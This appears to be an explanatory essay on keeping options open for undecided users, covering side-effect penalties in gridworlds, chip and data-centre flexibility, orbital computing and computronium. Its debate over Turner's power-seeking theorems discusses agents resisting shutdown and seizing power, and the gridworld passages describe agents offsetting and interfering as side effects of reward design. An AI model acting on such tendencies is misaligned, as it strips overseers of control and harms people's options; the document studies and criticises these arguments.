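Here *Vᵣ* is the most reward the agent could get if *r*, one of the |𝓡| functions in the set, were its goal. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) considered designers who notice a mistake in an agent's reward too late, such as after a factory robot has broken expensive equipment. They found that even randomly generated auxiliary rewards made the agent behave cautiously while still doing its task. This is encouraging for anyone who can't list the user's possible goals. But random goals can only show that the agent has closed off many possibilities, without giving extra weight to the few that a person might care about.

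The two formulas also treat gains differently. Suppose ore is worth 0.2 under each of the four goals and smelting it raises this to 1. A penalty that counts only losses, like relative reachability, is zero. The attainable utility formula counts any change, so its penalty is 0.8. The loss-only penalty would let an assistant build up resources for an undecided user, while the attainable utility penalty would discourage it from gaining abilities as well as losing them.

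The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline against which it measures loss. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi gridworld, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible loss, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. An AI that used this baseline while looking after a hillside would have a reason to stop anyone else from digging there.

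Measuring the agent's effects against a baseline in which it does nothing removes that incentive but creates an incentive for *offsetting*. In the Vase gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it off the end and break it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a departure from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

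Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To detect delayed effects, such as a vase that will break two steps later, the method also projects the futures with and without that action. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests, though Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

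In 2020 Krakovna and others tried rewarding an agent for the tasks it could still do after finishing its current one. The extra reward at the end of the current task is β × Σ F(i)Vᵢ(final state), where *F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i* and *Vᵢ* is how well the agent could then do it. This reward gave agents a reason to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, so the researchers filtered out future tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In gridworlds, the filtered version avoided interference and prevented side effects better than a simple penalty on irreversible actions. Someone has to supply *F*, which makes the assumption about goals explicit.

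These methods protect the agent's options, which may not be the same as its user's. An assistant that locked all the steel in a warehouse and held the only key would keep its own options open and close off everyone else's. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead trained assistants to increase the human's influence over what happens, without trying to guess the human's goal. The method did better than earlier ones on artificial tests and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It focuses on the user's options, but influence over outcomes is still a kind of average, so a user who wanted one particular hillside left alone might gain a lot of influence overall and still lose the only outcome they cared about.

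### Thorstad's criticism of counting goals

Turner and colleagues used POWER to argue that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid being shut down. Because the result for any one reward distribution proves little, they considered every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of every option that another offers, plus others, it has at least as much POWER under most rearrangements.

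Thorstad objects that this is weak evidence of what an actual agent will do. Most ways of reassigning moral value among helping an old lady, insulting her, mugging her and murdering her would make helping the wrong choice, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to attack her. Designers also don't pick reward functions at random. Even if power would help with most goals, agents may have other goals that count against seizing it. Thorstad has uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

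Thorstad's *Dreamland* example shows how much the argument depends on counting. It replaces the single shut-down state with a large network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep in these states and can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they instead reply that a sensible agent would see that those states are much alike, the number of states no longer proves that agents will resist being shut down. Splitting "bridge" into ten kinds of bridge exploits the same weakness.

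Tarsney defends part of the argument. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers everything another position does and something more. If the better position widens the choice in every direction, almost any agent that maximises expected utility would accept some small risk to reach it. This version of power avoids the Dreamland problem, because counting sheep is not literally one of the outcomes available in the two rooms. However, it ranks few pairs of options, since most real choices close something off. Tarsney also responds to the point about designers by arguing that if agents tend by default to seek power, designers may find it hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed the tendency. That response assumes that alignment is difficult, which Tarsney doesn't try to prove.

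In another reply, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjectured that different reward settings would train different internal goals into advanced agents, and that most of those goals would favour seeking power. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what anyone has proved. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that taking power away from people may not preserve an agent's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

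The criticism applies differently to an assistant whose user is undecided. Here the spread of goals describes a real person who might come to want any of several things, rather than an outsider's ignorance about what designers will choose, so averaging over goals makes sense. But knowing what holds for most rearrangements of its beliefs doesn't help the assistant, because, as Thorstad observes, an agent uncertain about its reward acts on the probabilities it has. It therefore needs a particular distribution, except where one option includes everything that another offers. For example, raw steel offers everything that girders do if there is still time to make them.

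### Checking that an AI serves different values equally well

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applies a similar standard to the AI itself. He says the strategy-stealing assumption can describe a property of a single AI, that of being equally good at optimising for all the different things people might want from it. *Value-neutrality verification* would mean checking that an AI has this property.

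Hubinger is concerned about an AI that sincerely tries to do what people ask but doesn't work out for them what they really want. If it is much better at pursuing values that are easy to specify, such as higher output, than ones that are hard to specify, it will gradually advance the easy ones at the expense of the others. This would happen even though nobody chose it and the AI disobeyed no one. Hubinger also hopes the check could help researchers separate an AI's ability to optimise from the goals it optimises for, which would make its alignment easier to verify.

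Another researcher questioned the idea in a reply to Hubinger, asking why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the values it understands until it understands the rest. This would work much like the robot's pause before adding the filling, but an AI competing with others might not be able to wait. The same researcher doubted that people could separate optimisation cleanly from goals, and was unsure whether it makes sense to call an optimiser neutral without specifying its surroundings.

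The steel example supports the doubt about surroundings. An AI might be equally skilled at designing bridges, warehouses, pipelines and ships. But if it has already turned all the steel into girders, it will serve a user who wants a ship only a tenth as well as one who wants a bridge. A test of the AI's skill alone would not detect this, so the test must also cover the resources the AI controls and the forms they are in.

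Serving every goal equally is also not enough. If an AI cut the steel into scraps worth 0.1 under every goal, it would serve all four equally, but the scraps would be worse than the girders for two goals and better for none. A useful check has to measure both how well the AI serves each goal and how much the results differ.

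## Computer chips and data centres: how general is general-purpose hardware?

Owners of steel girders who change their goals have to rework the steel or sell it, but owners of computers may only need to load a different program. Computing hardware therefore seems a good thing to build when people have not decided what they want, because they could later use the same machine to design a bridge, forecast floods or translate poetry.

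Hardware can be general in two ways. A chip has *generality of software* if it runs many different programs well, and *generality of matter* if its silicon and copper can become something other than a computer. Most chips have much more of the first than of the second. A large processor of 800 square millimetres contains roughly 1.5 grams of silicon, which would cost a few cents as raw material. Nearly all its value is in the pattern of transistors on its surface, which melting destroys. A scrap dealer can recover copper and gold from a circuit board, but not the work that made the chip expensive. Steel loses less when it is melted, because the metal from a girder is still useful steel.

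If computers keep options open, they do so mainly through software, and chips differ greatly in the range of software they can run.

### From processors to single-purpose chips

A central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in an ordinary computer, has to run almost any program reasonably fast, so its designers can't optimise it for any one of them. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is more specialised. As Thompson and Spanuth (2021) explain in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's frequency but does about 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle, so it could be about 33 times as fast on a suitable task. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, reported a speed-up of at least 35 times in 2017 for AlexNet, a neural network that recognises images. But a GPU also needs at least six times as many clock cycles to fetch data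 from its nearest memory, so it does badly on programs whose next step is hard to predict.

Specialised chips do best on tasks with many calculations that can run at once, follow a regular pattern, need little data from memory and tolerate low precision. Neural networks suit them well but databases do not, even though an expert told Thompson and Spanuth that a specialised database processor would be very useful. A warehouse full of GPUs will therefore serve an owner who wants to train neural networks much better than one who wants to search records.

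A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) contains blocks of logic joined by switches, and its user can rewire it after manufacture by loading a new configuration. An *application-specific integrated circuit* (ASIC) is designed for a particular task, and its circuits cannot be changed after manufacture.

Efficiency does not rise steadily from one kind of chip to the next. *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz, 2018) cites a comparison in which a high-end GPU used up to five times as much power as an FPGA when running AlexNet. Yet FPGAs run at lower frequencies and have less raw performance than GPUs or ASICs.

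### The price of rewiring

*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) is still the cleanest measurement of what hardware loses by being flexible. Kuon and Rose implemented each of a varied set of circuit designs twice, once on an FPGA and once as an ASIC. Both versions used 90-nanometre manufacturing, so the differences between them came mostly from programmability rather than better manufacturing.

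For circuits that used only the FPGA's basic logic, the FPGA needed on average 35 times as much area as the ASIC (range 17 to 54). It was 3.4 times slower with the fastest version of the chip and 4.6 times slower with the slowest. It also used about 14 times as much dynamic power, which is the power a circuit uses when its signals change. Matching the ASIC's speed by running copies of the circuit in parallel would take at least 119 times the area.

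Kuon and Rose traced most of the extra area to the wiring. In their model of a similar FPGA, the parts that compute and store bits took up only 3.4 percent of the area. Most of the rest let users connect those parts in different ways, though each user uses only a few of the possible connections. That small share alone would make the FPGA about 29 times as large as the ASIC.

FPGA makers can narrow the area and power gaps with ASICs by building in fixed multipliers and blocks of memory, which many users need. For designs that used both, the average area fell to 18 times that of an ASIC, and the power to about 7 times. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using everything on the chip would need only 4.7 times the area. The multipliers are less flexible than the logic they replace but, like the first steelworks, they are useful for most later projects.

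In a 2018 study, Boutros and colleagues built three designs for running image-recognition neural networks, again as both FPGAs and ASICs. The FPGAs needed 8.7 times as much area on average and were between 2.8 and 6.3 times slower. This doesn't prove that the penalty for flexibility had shrunk since 2007, because the circuits were different and made heavy use of multipliers and memory. In the part of the chip that does most of the arithmetic, the FPGAs still needed between 13 and 31 times as much area.

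In *Pipeline-Stage—Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations of a RISC-V Processor*, Darvishi (2025) found that delays in the FPGA still came mainly from signals passing through its programmable connections. In realistic designs, these delays are often two to five times as long as those in the logic. However, Darvishi compared a 20-nanometre FPGA with a 7-nanometre ASIC, so the overall difference in speed reflects the ASIC's newer manufacturing process as well as the FPGA's flexibility.

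All these overheads are far higher than the 10 or 15 percent extra that one car manufacturer paid for machine tools it could reconfigure. Suppose that a programmable chip needs ten times as much silicon as a fixed one for the same work, and that the fixed chip is useless for anything else. An owner who cares only about the average amount of useful work should choose the fixed chip whenever it has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the right one. But if the chance is only slightly higher than that, the owner will usually end up with a useless chip, which would be a poor outcome for an assistant that is supposed to keep its user's options open.

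People still buy flexible chips because the best circuit for a task keeps changing. Boutros, Arora and Betz (2024) argue in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning* that neural networks change too quickly, and are used in too many different systems, for custom chips to be practical outside the largest markets.

### Why computing began to fragment

For decades, most users didn't need to choose between flexibility and speed, because general-purpose CPUs improved quickly. Sales funded research into better CPUs, which attracted more buyers and so funded more research.

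When CPUs were improving by 48 percent a year, a specialised chip that started out twice as fast would lose its lead in less than two years. At 8 percent a year, the rate between 2008 and 2013, it would keep its lead for nine years. That gives the owner much longer to recover the cost of designing the chip, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology in 2018, or $30 million with an older generation.

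By one estimate, a user would have to need about 83,000 chips before it was worthwhile to switch from CPUs to a specialised chip 100 times as fast. When CPU progress slowed, that number fell to about 15,000. For a specialised chip only twice as fast, it fell from about a million to 81,000.

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the old cycle then runs in reverse. Users who switch to specialised chips no longer help pay for better CPUs, so CPUs improve more slowly and more users switch. Users whose tasks suit specialised chips move into a "fast lane". Those left on CPUs include scientists with unusual calculations, people whose calculations change too often and small users who can't combine their demand. Cloud companies can help some of them by paying for specialised chips and renting them out.

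If this is right, keeping a stock of general-purpose computers becomes a less effective way to stay neutral, even if the computers themselves don't change. If an owner later wants to run an unusual calculation, few other people will have been paying to make it faster.

Software can also lock users into specialised hardware. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of adapting programs to specialised processors at $11 per line of code, so adapting a million-line program would cost $11 million. Once somebody has paid for this, the program tends to stay on the specialised hardware. The reconversion cost of a computer can therefore include rewriting its programs, even when the chip could run the new version.

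### Chips for one kind of model

Some companies have tried to make chips much more specialised than the GPU. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Sohu could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, or AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Etched said that, in return, a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

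Etched argued that GPUs waste most of their area on programmability, and calculated that only about 3 percent of an H100's transistors do the multiplications that neural networks rely on. This is close to Kuon and Rose's 3.4 percent for an FPGA, but it is a poorer measure of how much is lost to flexibility, because much of a GPU consists of memory and circuitry for moving data, which a chip for transformers needs too.

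Etched admitted that its chips would be useless if another design, such as the state-space model, replaced the transformer. Two years later, Etched (2026) announced that its systems were already running Mamba, a state-space model, and that it had designed them for "models of all shapes". The announcement does not mention Sohu or explain the change, but the company had committed entirely to one architecture and was now advertising that it could run others. It also had over $1 billion in customer contracts.

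Taalas, a Canadian start-up, went further towards specialisation. Its HC1 chip, released in early 2026, can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are built into the circuit. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* compares how fast different hardware produces tokens (words or parts of words) when running that model.

| Hardware | What it can run | Tokens per second for each user |
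|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Most programs that suit a GPU | about 230 |
| Groq | A range of AI models | 609 |
| SambaNova | A range of AI models | 916 |
| Cerebras | A range of AI models | 1,936 |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B only | about 17,000 |

The HC1 is about 74 times as fast as the H200 for each user, but that overstates how much speed is lost to the H200's flexibility. A GPU handles many users' requests together, so its total output is much higher than its speed for any one of them. Taalas also stored the weights with only 3 or 6 bits each, which makes the answers somewhat worse. According to Taalas's co-founder Bajic in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the hardware costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power, and these figures are more useful to an owner. HC1 users can still change how much text the model considers at once and adjust its behaviour with small sets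 of extra weights.

If a hardwired chip is cheap enough, its owner might not need a flexible one. Suppose a GPU would run whatever model its owner wanted for five years, and a hardwired chip could do the same work at a twentieth of the building cost. After three months of use, the hardwired chip would have done as much work per dollar of hardware as the GPU would in five years. When the owner wanted another model, they could order another chip, which Taalas says it can produce in two months. Elektroniktidningen's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* reports that a new model requires changing the chip's metal layers but not completely redesigning it, and that training a model costs about a hundred times as much as developing the chip for it.

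The flexibility then lies in the factory's ability to make new chips, since a chip for one model can never become a chip for another. Switching models this way is possible only while a factory has spare capacity, and few companies own suitable factories. The number of firms with the most advanced factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Each change of model also uses new silicon and leaves old chips that nobody can use. Owners who plan to replace their hardware whenever their goals change have to keep some raw material and manufacturing capacity in reserve.

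Large buyers and sellers of chips have so far kept a good deal of flexibility. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the start-up's technology with its own programmable GPUs (AMD, 2026). Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology since December 2025. Google's TPU and Microsoft's Maia 200 are application-specific chips (ASICs), but both can run many different AI models. In February 2026, AMD announced a plan for Meta to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with a version customised for Meta's workloads (AMD, 2026).

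These cases fit one part of Thompson and Spanuth's argument well, because AI has largely moved away from the CPU. They fit less well with the idea that each application will end up on its own narrow hardware, since companies that don't know which model they will want next year still seem willing to pay for chips that can run several. A few examples can't show how the whole market divides, though, and hardwired chips would become more attractive if a model stayed popular for several years.

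### What a data centre can become

A data centre also includes land, a grid connection, a building and a cooling system, which can outlast several generations of chips. These longer-lived parts matter more as investment grows. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand for data centres will roughly double to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030. McKinsey puts the investment needed at up to $7 trillion.

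Here is a rough judgement of how much of each layer would still be useful if the owner's goal changed.

| Layer | Another AI model | Other computing | A factory | Land left wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | All | All | Most | Some, after restoration |
| Grid connection | All | All | Most | None |
| Building | Most | Most | Some | None |
| Cooling | Most, if the chips are similar | Some | Little | None |
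| Programmable chips | Most | Some | Little | None |
| Chips for one model | None | None | None | None |

The grid connection is probably the most widely useful layer that anyone has to build. Forethought reports that new data centres face queues of several years. It cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that power plants completed in 2023 took a median of about five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. The finding doesn't cover data centres, but it shows how slow new connections are. Whoever takes over a connected site can avoid some of this wait, whether they want to run computers or smelt aluminium. Some AI companies avoid the queue by generating their own power. For example, xAI reportedly installed hundreds of megawatts of gas generation in Memphis, and a later occupant could use that electricity for something else.

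Cooling depends more on the chips. One Cerebras processor, which takes up a whole silicon wafer, gives off 15 kilowatts of heat, while a Taalas card uses about 200 watts and needs no liquid cooling. A hall built for liquid-cooled chips would still work for Taalas cards, but much of the plumbing would be unnecessary. The opposite change is harder, because an air-cooled hall may need rebuilding before it can take hotter chips.

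A modern Bitcoin mining chip can compute only one function, so a mining company that switches to AI has to replace all its chips and usually has to improve the cooling. But it can keep its land and grid connection, and several mining companies have made the switch since 2024.

The history of cryptocurrency mining shows the benefit of programmable chips. Miners once used GPUs, but after specialised mining chips arrived, it became cheaper to throw the GPUs away than to mine with them, according to Etched. Those GPUs could still run games or train neural networks, whereas an outdated mining chip has almost no second use.

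An AI chip may have a low second-hand price because of its age rather than because it was too specialised. Like the machine tools from the aircraft factories, chips lose value with age, largely because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. When chips improve more slowly, old ones are worth keeping for longer. In 2016 Intel's chief executive said that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four, which Thompson and Spanuth attribute to slower improvement in CPUs.

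### Data centres in orbit

On Earth, an owner can replace the chips and keep the rest of the data centre. That will be much harder in orbit, where several companies plan to build data centres. SpaceX has applied to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, and Google plans to launch satellites carrying its TPUs.

Orbital data centres are attractive because a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. But launching costs about $1,500 per kilogram, and Forethought estimates that this would have to fall to about $250 for solar power in space to match the cost of off-grid power on Earth. At $50, solar power in space would be cheaper than any current source on Earth. Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centres to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first,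 but thinks much of the new capacity could go into space during the 2030s.

Forethought's model assumes that nobody will repair the satellites. If 9 percent of the chips fail each year, about 62 percent will still work after five years, and the solar panels and radiators that served the others will sit unused. A technician on the ground could put new chips into the same racks, but the owner of an orbital data centre has to launch whole new satellites. Forethought estimates that this adds about 40 percent to the launches and non-chip hardware needed over a data centre's lifetime. The failure rate comes from Meta's experience of training Llama 3 on Earth, so the rate in orbit could be higher or lower.

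Forethought's estimate covers only broken chips, but the same problem would arise if the owner wanted to replace working chips. A data centre in Tennessee could replace its GPUs with chips for a new kind of model and keep its grid connection. A satellite's owner would have to keep using the old chips or abandon the panels and radiators along with them.

A satellite's software is much easier to change than its hardware. Engineers can send it a new model by radio, and a Chinese constellation has already run Alibaba's Qwen3 in orbit. But orbital data centres will probably be limited to running finished models at first, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly and the links between satellites are slow. On the ground, the same GPU could both train and run models, so putting it in orbit rules out some of its computing uses as well as almost all other uses of its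 material. Satellites in low orbit normally burn up at the end of their lives, and nobody can recover the metal.

Orbital data centres leave more of the Earth's surface alone because they don't need a large site or a grid connection. Forethought also expects them to cause less continuing environmental harm than data centres that run on grid power or natural gas. Someone who later wanted the land untouched might therefore prefer computers in orbit, although the materials in them could never be used for anything else.

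## Turning matter into computing substrate

Today's data centres use so little of the Earth's matter that people who want it for other purposes hardly notice. Some writers on AI have asked what would happen if a very capable system turned most of the matter it could reach into computers. They call the ideal material *computronium*. *Computronium* (JoshuaFox, 2012), an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, defines it as the arrangement of a given amount of matter that makes the best possible computer. *Computing substrate* is a broader term for any matter arranged to compute.

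The wiki entry gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To improve its chances, this AI would turn all available mass into computers. JoshuaFox adds that many other goals would lead to the same behaviour, as long as more computing helps and the matter, time or effort used to build the computers wouldn't serve the goal better in another way.

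### Why computers look neutral

There are two arguments for converting matter into computers on behalf of people who haven't decided what they want. First, a universal computer can run any program, given enough memory and time, so its owner doesn't have to choose the program before building it. Second, almost any goal benefits from planning and simulation. Someone who later wants a bridge, a medicine or a restored valley can test thousands of versions in software and build only the best.

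Experience on Earth gives this some support. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting at MIT about how astronomers might detect enormous alien computers. It calls computation "highly fungible and elastic", because people have kept finding new uses for general-purpose computers as the machines became more efficient. A good is fungible if one unit can replace another, and demand for it is elastic if people buy a lot more when the price falls.

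People have always added computers to a world that already had farms, roads and hospitals. Their demand for more computing shows only that another computer is useful when everything else is in good supply. They might not want more computers if each one replaced a farm.

Carrying out a plan also requires leftover material. An owner who turns all their steel into computers can design an excellent bridge but has no steel left to build it. They could dismantle some of the computers to recover the steel, but this would take a lot of resources.

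### Goals that are not computations

Some people want matter to be in a particular form, such as a wilderness, a healthy body or the valley where they grew up. Computers made from a river's matter could simulate the river, but anyone who wanted the river itself would still have lost it.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an owner will turn out to have a goal of this kind, for which computers are useless. An owner who had converted everything would then have nothing left to use for that goal, while one who had converted only 1 percent could still use the other 99 percent, unless the converted part included the place they cared about.

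A simulation might be enough for some goals, though people are likely to disagree about simulated valleys as they do about replanted ones. An AI could scan the valley before converting it and rebuild it later, but only from the details it had recorded. The disagreement is deeper for living bodies. Some people would regard an accurate simulation of themselves as survival, and others as a copy made after their death.

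Some people would see no loss in the conversion. JoshuaFox mentions theories that value intelligence for its own sake, such as Hugo de Garis's, on which turning all matter into a thinking machine could be a good outcome. If every possible goal were of this type, computing substrate would be close to goal-neutral. But an AI that converts everything on this basis is deciding in advance what people who are still undecided will want.

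### No single best computer

Even if all the possible goals were computations, the owner would still have to choose what kind of computer to build, because a universal computer can run every program but not all of them equally well.

One trade-off is between matter and energy. It follows from *Landauer's limit*, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which is the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit:

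E = kT ln 2.

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into a single state. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2, so the computer has to release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Because the limit is proportional to *T*, a colder computer can erase more bits per joule.

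Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, applies this limit to the largest computers that a star could power. A *Dyson sphere* is a swarm of satellites that catches much of a star's light. Each satellite would absorb light on one side, use the energy to compute and radiate the waste heat into space from the other side. A cold surface radiates much less heat than a hot one of the same size, so a cold swarm needs a much larger area, and more matter, to get rid of the same energy. Wright finds that a complete sphere could perform at most

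r = (4/3) × L/(kT∗ ln 2) × [√(R/R∗) − 1]

operations per second, each erasing one bit. *L* is the star's power output, *T*∗ its surface temperature and *R*∗ its radius, while *R* is the distance from the star to the satellites. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing at a fixed temperature.

The table shows the formula's results for a star like the Sun, assuming a layer of matter 1 centimetre thick. An astronomical unit (au) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The last two columns are relative to a sphere at 1 au.

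| Distance from the star | Matter needed | Temperature | Total computation | Computation per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 au | Slightly less than the Moon | 1,240 K | 0.27 | 27 |
| 1 au | About one Earth | 390 K | 1 | 1 |
| 10 au | About one Saturn | 120 K | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| 100 au | Over 20 times all the planets | 39 K | 11 | 0.001 |

Hot, compact designs get the most computation from each tonne, while cold, large ones get the most from each joule. The smallest sphere in the table may be too hot to work, because Leitl (2002), in *RE*, a message to a mailing list about future technology, expected computing matter to deteriorate above about 1,000 K. Wright points out that doubling the mass of a large sphere adds only about 20 percent to its computation, and therefore expects builders to prefer fairly warm designs.

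The best layout also depends on what the energy is for. A "Matrioshka brain" is a proposed set of nested spheres in which each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that for computers working at Landauer's limit the inner spheres add nothing, because a single outer sphere could do all the same calculations. Nesting does help living things. Five nested spheres could supply habitats with about 3.6 times the star's output in useful work by reusing the same energy, while one sphere could never supply more than the star's output. Nesting might also suit computers that work far above Landauer's limit, because they resemble habitats in this respect. An owner who builds early may therefore choose a layout that better technology later makes wasteful.

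Another trade-off is between power and delay. Curtis and colleagues estimate that the communication delay would be about 10 minutes in a swarm around a Sun-like star, and days to years around a very large black hole, which could supply far more power. They suggest that delay may matter more than power to whether such a machine can act as a single mind. A program that needed a million exchanges across the swarm, each depending on the last, would take about 19 years at 10 minutes each. In a machine one metre across, light could make a million crossings in about 3 milliseconds. Delay would have little effect on programs that divide into independent parts.

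Storing and moving large amounts of data calls for another design. Curtis and colleagues consider a swarm 3.3 light years from a black hole of 10 million solar masses. A spacecraft carrying stored data might take tens of thousands of years to arrive, but it would deliver about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) or more sooner than a link of a few gigabits per second could. A swarm that specialised in archives would need plenty of memory and courier spacecraft, which would be of little use to someone who wanted quick answers.

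### When the programs have moral claims

The owner of a computer that is running a weather forecast can switch it to another program at any time. If the computer is running a mind, the owner may not be entitled to switch it, even though the hardware is the same. Similarly, the owner of an empty block of flats can turn it into offices, but once tenants have moved in, the owner has obligations to them.

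In this case, building the computer closes off some of the owner's options, and using it closes off more. Cheap energy and better machines would not restore the options lost through use, because a duty to someone rules them out.

Nobody knows which programs would have such claims. Curtis and colleagues suggest that a tightly integrated swarm might, with the right architecture, "achieve measurable consciousness", while a looser one would be more like an ecosystem of separate minds. Leitl thought many inhabitants of a solar system full of computers might not be sentient, and asked whether the stored bits would be "beings, or archives". An owner can delete an archive without wronging it, although other people may miss its contents.

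An AI could also create minds unintentionally. To work out what undecided people would want, it might simulate them in detail, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious. Bostrom has called the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime". Working out what they would want is the use that makes computers most attractive to undecided people, and it is therefore also one of the uses most likely to create new obligations.

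Pausing a mind would free its processor, and storing it would take little matter. If a mind took 10¹⁸ bits and a kilogram of molecular memory could hold 10²⁴ bits, one kilogram could store a million paused minds. But a mind might have a claim to go on living rather than just stay in storage, and honouring that claim would take energy for as long as it lived.

New minds could also change whose goals count. Suppose an AI is looking after resources for a million people who haven't decided how to use them, and it starts running a billion minds. If a fair decision has to give the new minds equal weight, whoever selected them has largely determined the result.

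This is a reason to run only programs that almost certainly have no moral claims until people know more about which ones do. The reasoning is the same as for the valley, since an owner can start a mind later but can't undo having started one. However, someone who thinks creating happy minds is important would count every year of delay as a loss.

### Matter as fuel

Matter can supply energy as well as material for computers. By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. At Landauer's limit, that is enough energy to erase about 3 × 10³⁷ bits at 300 K and 100 times as many at 3 K, which is one argument for waiting until the universe is colder.

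Actual machines would get much less. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, enough for about 2 × 10³⁵ erasures per kilogram at 300 K. Today's chips also use about a million times the energy of Landauer's limit each time they switch, according to Thornton (2026) in *RENESIS*.

Once an owner has burned a kilogram of matter, it can't serve as memory. Leitl's message quotes a calculation by Anders Sandberg of how to divide matter between the two uses. Suppose the owner burns a fraction *f* of the matter and stores the results in what remains, at *x* bits per kilogram. If each erasure the fuel pays for produces one bit worth keeping, the memory is exactly full when the fuel runs out if

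x(1 − f) = f × c²/(kT ln 2).

For molecular memory that stores *x* = 10²⁴ bits per kilogram at 3 K, the fraction of matter to burn, *f*, is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The owner should therefore burn less than a trillionth of a gram of each kilogram, because burning more would produce more results than the remaining matter could store. If *x* were 10⁵⁰, close to the highest density that physics may allow, the owner should burn nearly everything. The owner should burn half when *x* is about 3 × 10³⁹, which Sandberg guessed would require matter as dense as that in a collapsed star.

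If the owner wants to keep every result, then, matter is worth far more as storage than as fuel for any memory that people know how to build. An owner willing to overwrite old results could use the energy of one kilogram of matter to erase another kilogram of molecular memory about 30 trillion times at 300 K. How much matter to burn therefore depends on whether the owner wants to preserve results or continue computing.

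The conflict also depends on the kind of fuel. Leitl asked whether Sandberg meant fusion or the complete conversion of matter into energy, perhaps with tiny black holes. With fusion, hydrogen is the best fuel, while silicon and iron yield little or nothing, so an owner could build computers out of rock and save the hydrogen. With complete conversion, all matter is fuel, but turning rock into a computer doesn't reduce the amount of fuel it contains. Making the computer uses some free energy in either case, but most of the loss comes later, when the owner burns fuel to run it.

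### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasures. When an ordinary computer adds 3 and 5, it keeps the answer, 8, but usually discards the record that the inputs were 3 and 5 rather than 2 and 6. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett described a computer that would finish a calculation, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to its starting state, leaving no other trace of it.

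Such a computer needs gates that never lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A *Toffoli gate* has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if both of them are 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and applying the gate again restores the original state. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, states that physics sets no minimum energy for gates like this. The computer as a whole would still dissipate some energy because, as Wright notes, it would have to correct errors, which erases information.

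In practice, reversible gates could save energy long before chips get anywhere near Landauer's limit. Thornton explains that an ordinary chip switches a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply. If the wire has capacitance *C* and the supply has voltage *V*, each switch wastes ½*CV*². An *adiabatic* chip instead raises the voltage gradually, over a time τ, through a resistance *R*. It wastes only

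(RC/τ) × CV²

and later returns the rest of the energy to the supply. Taking twice as long halves the waste, until leaking current, which gets worse with time, outweighs the gain. But the charge can flow back only if the circuit can undo its calculation. A gate that erases a bit therefore wastes the full switching energy, around a million times Landauer's limit.

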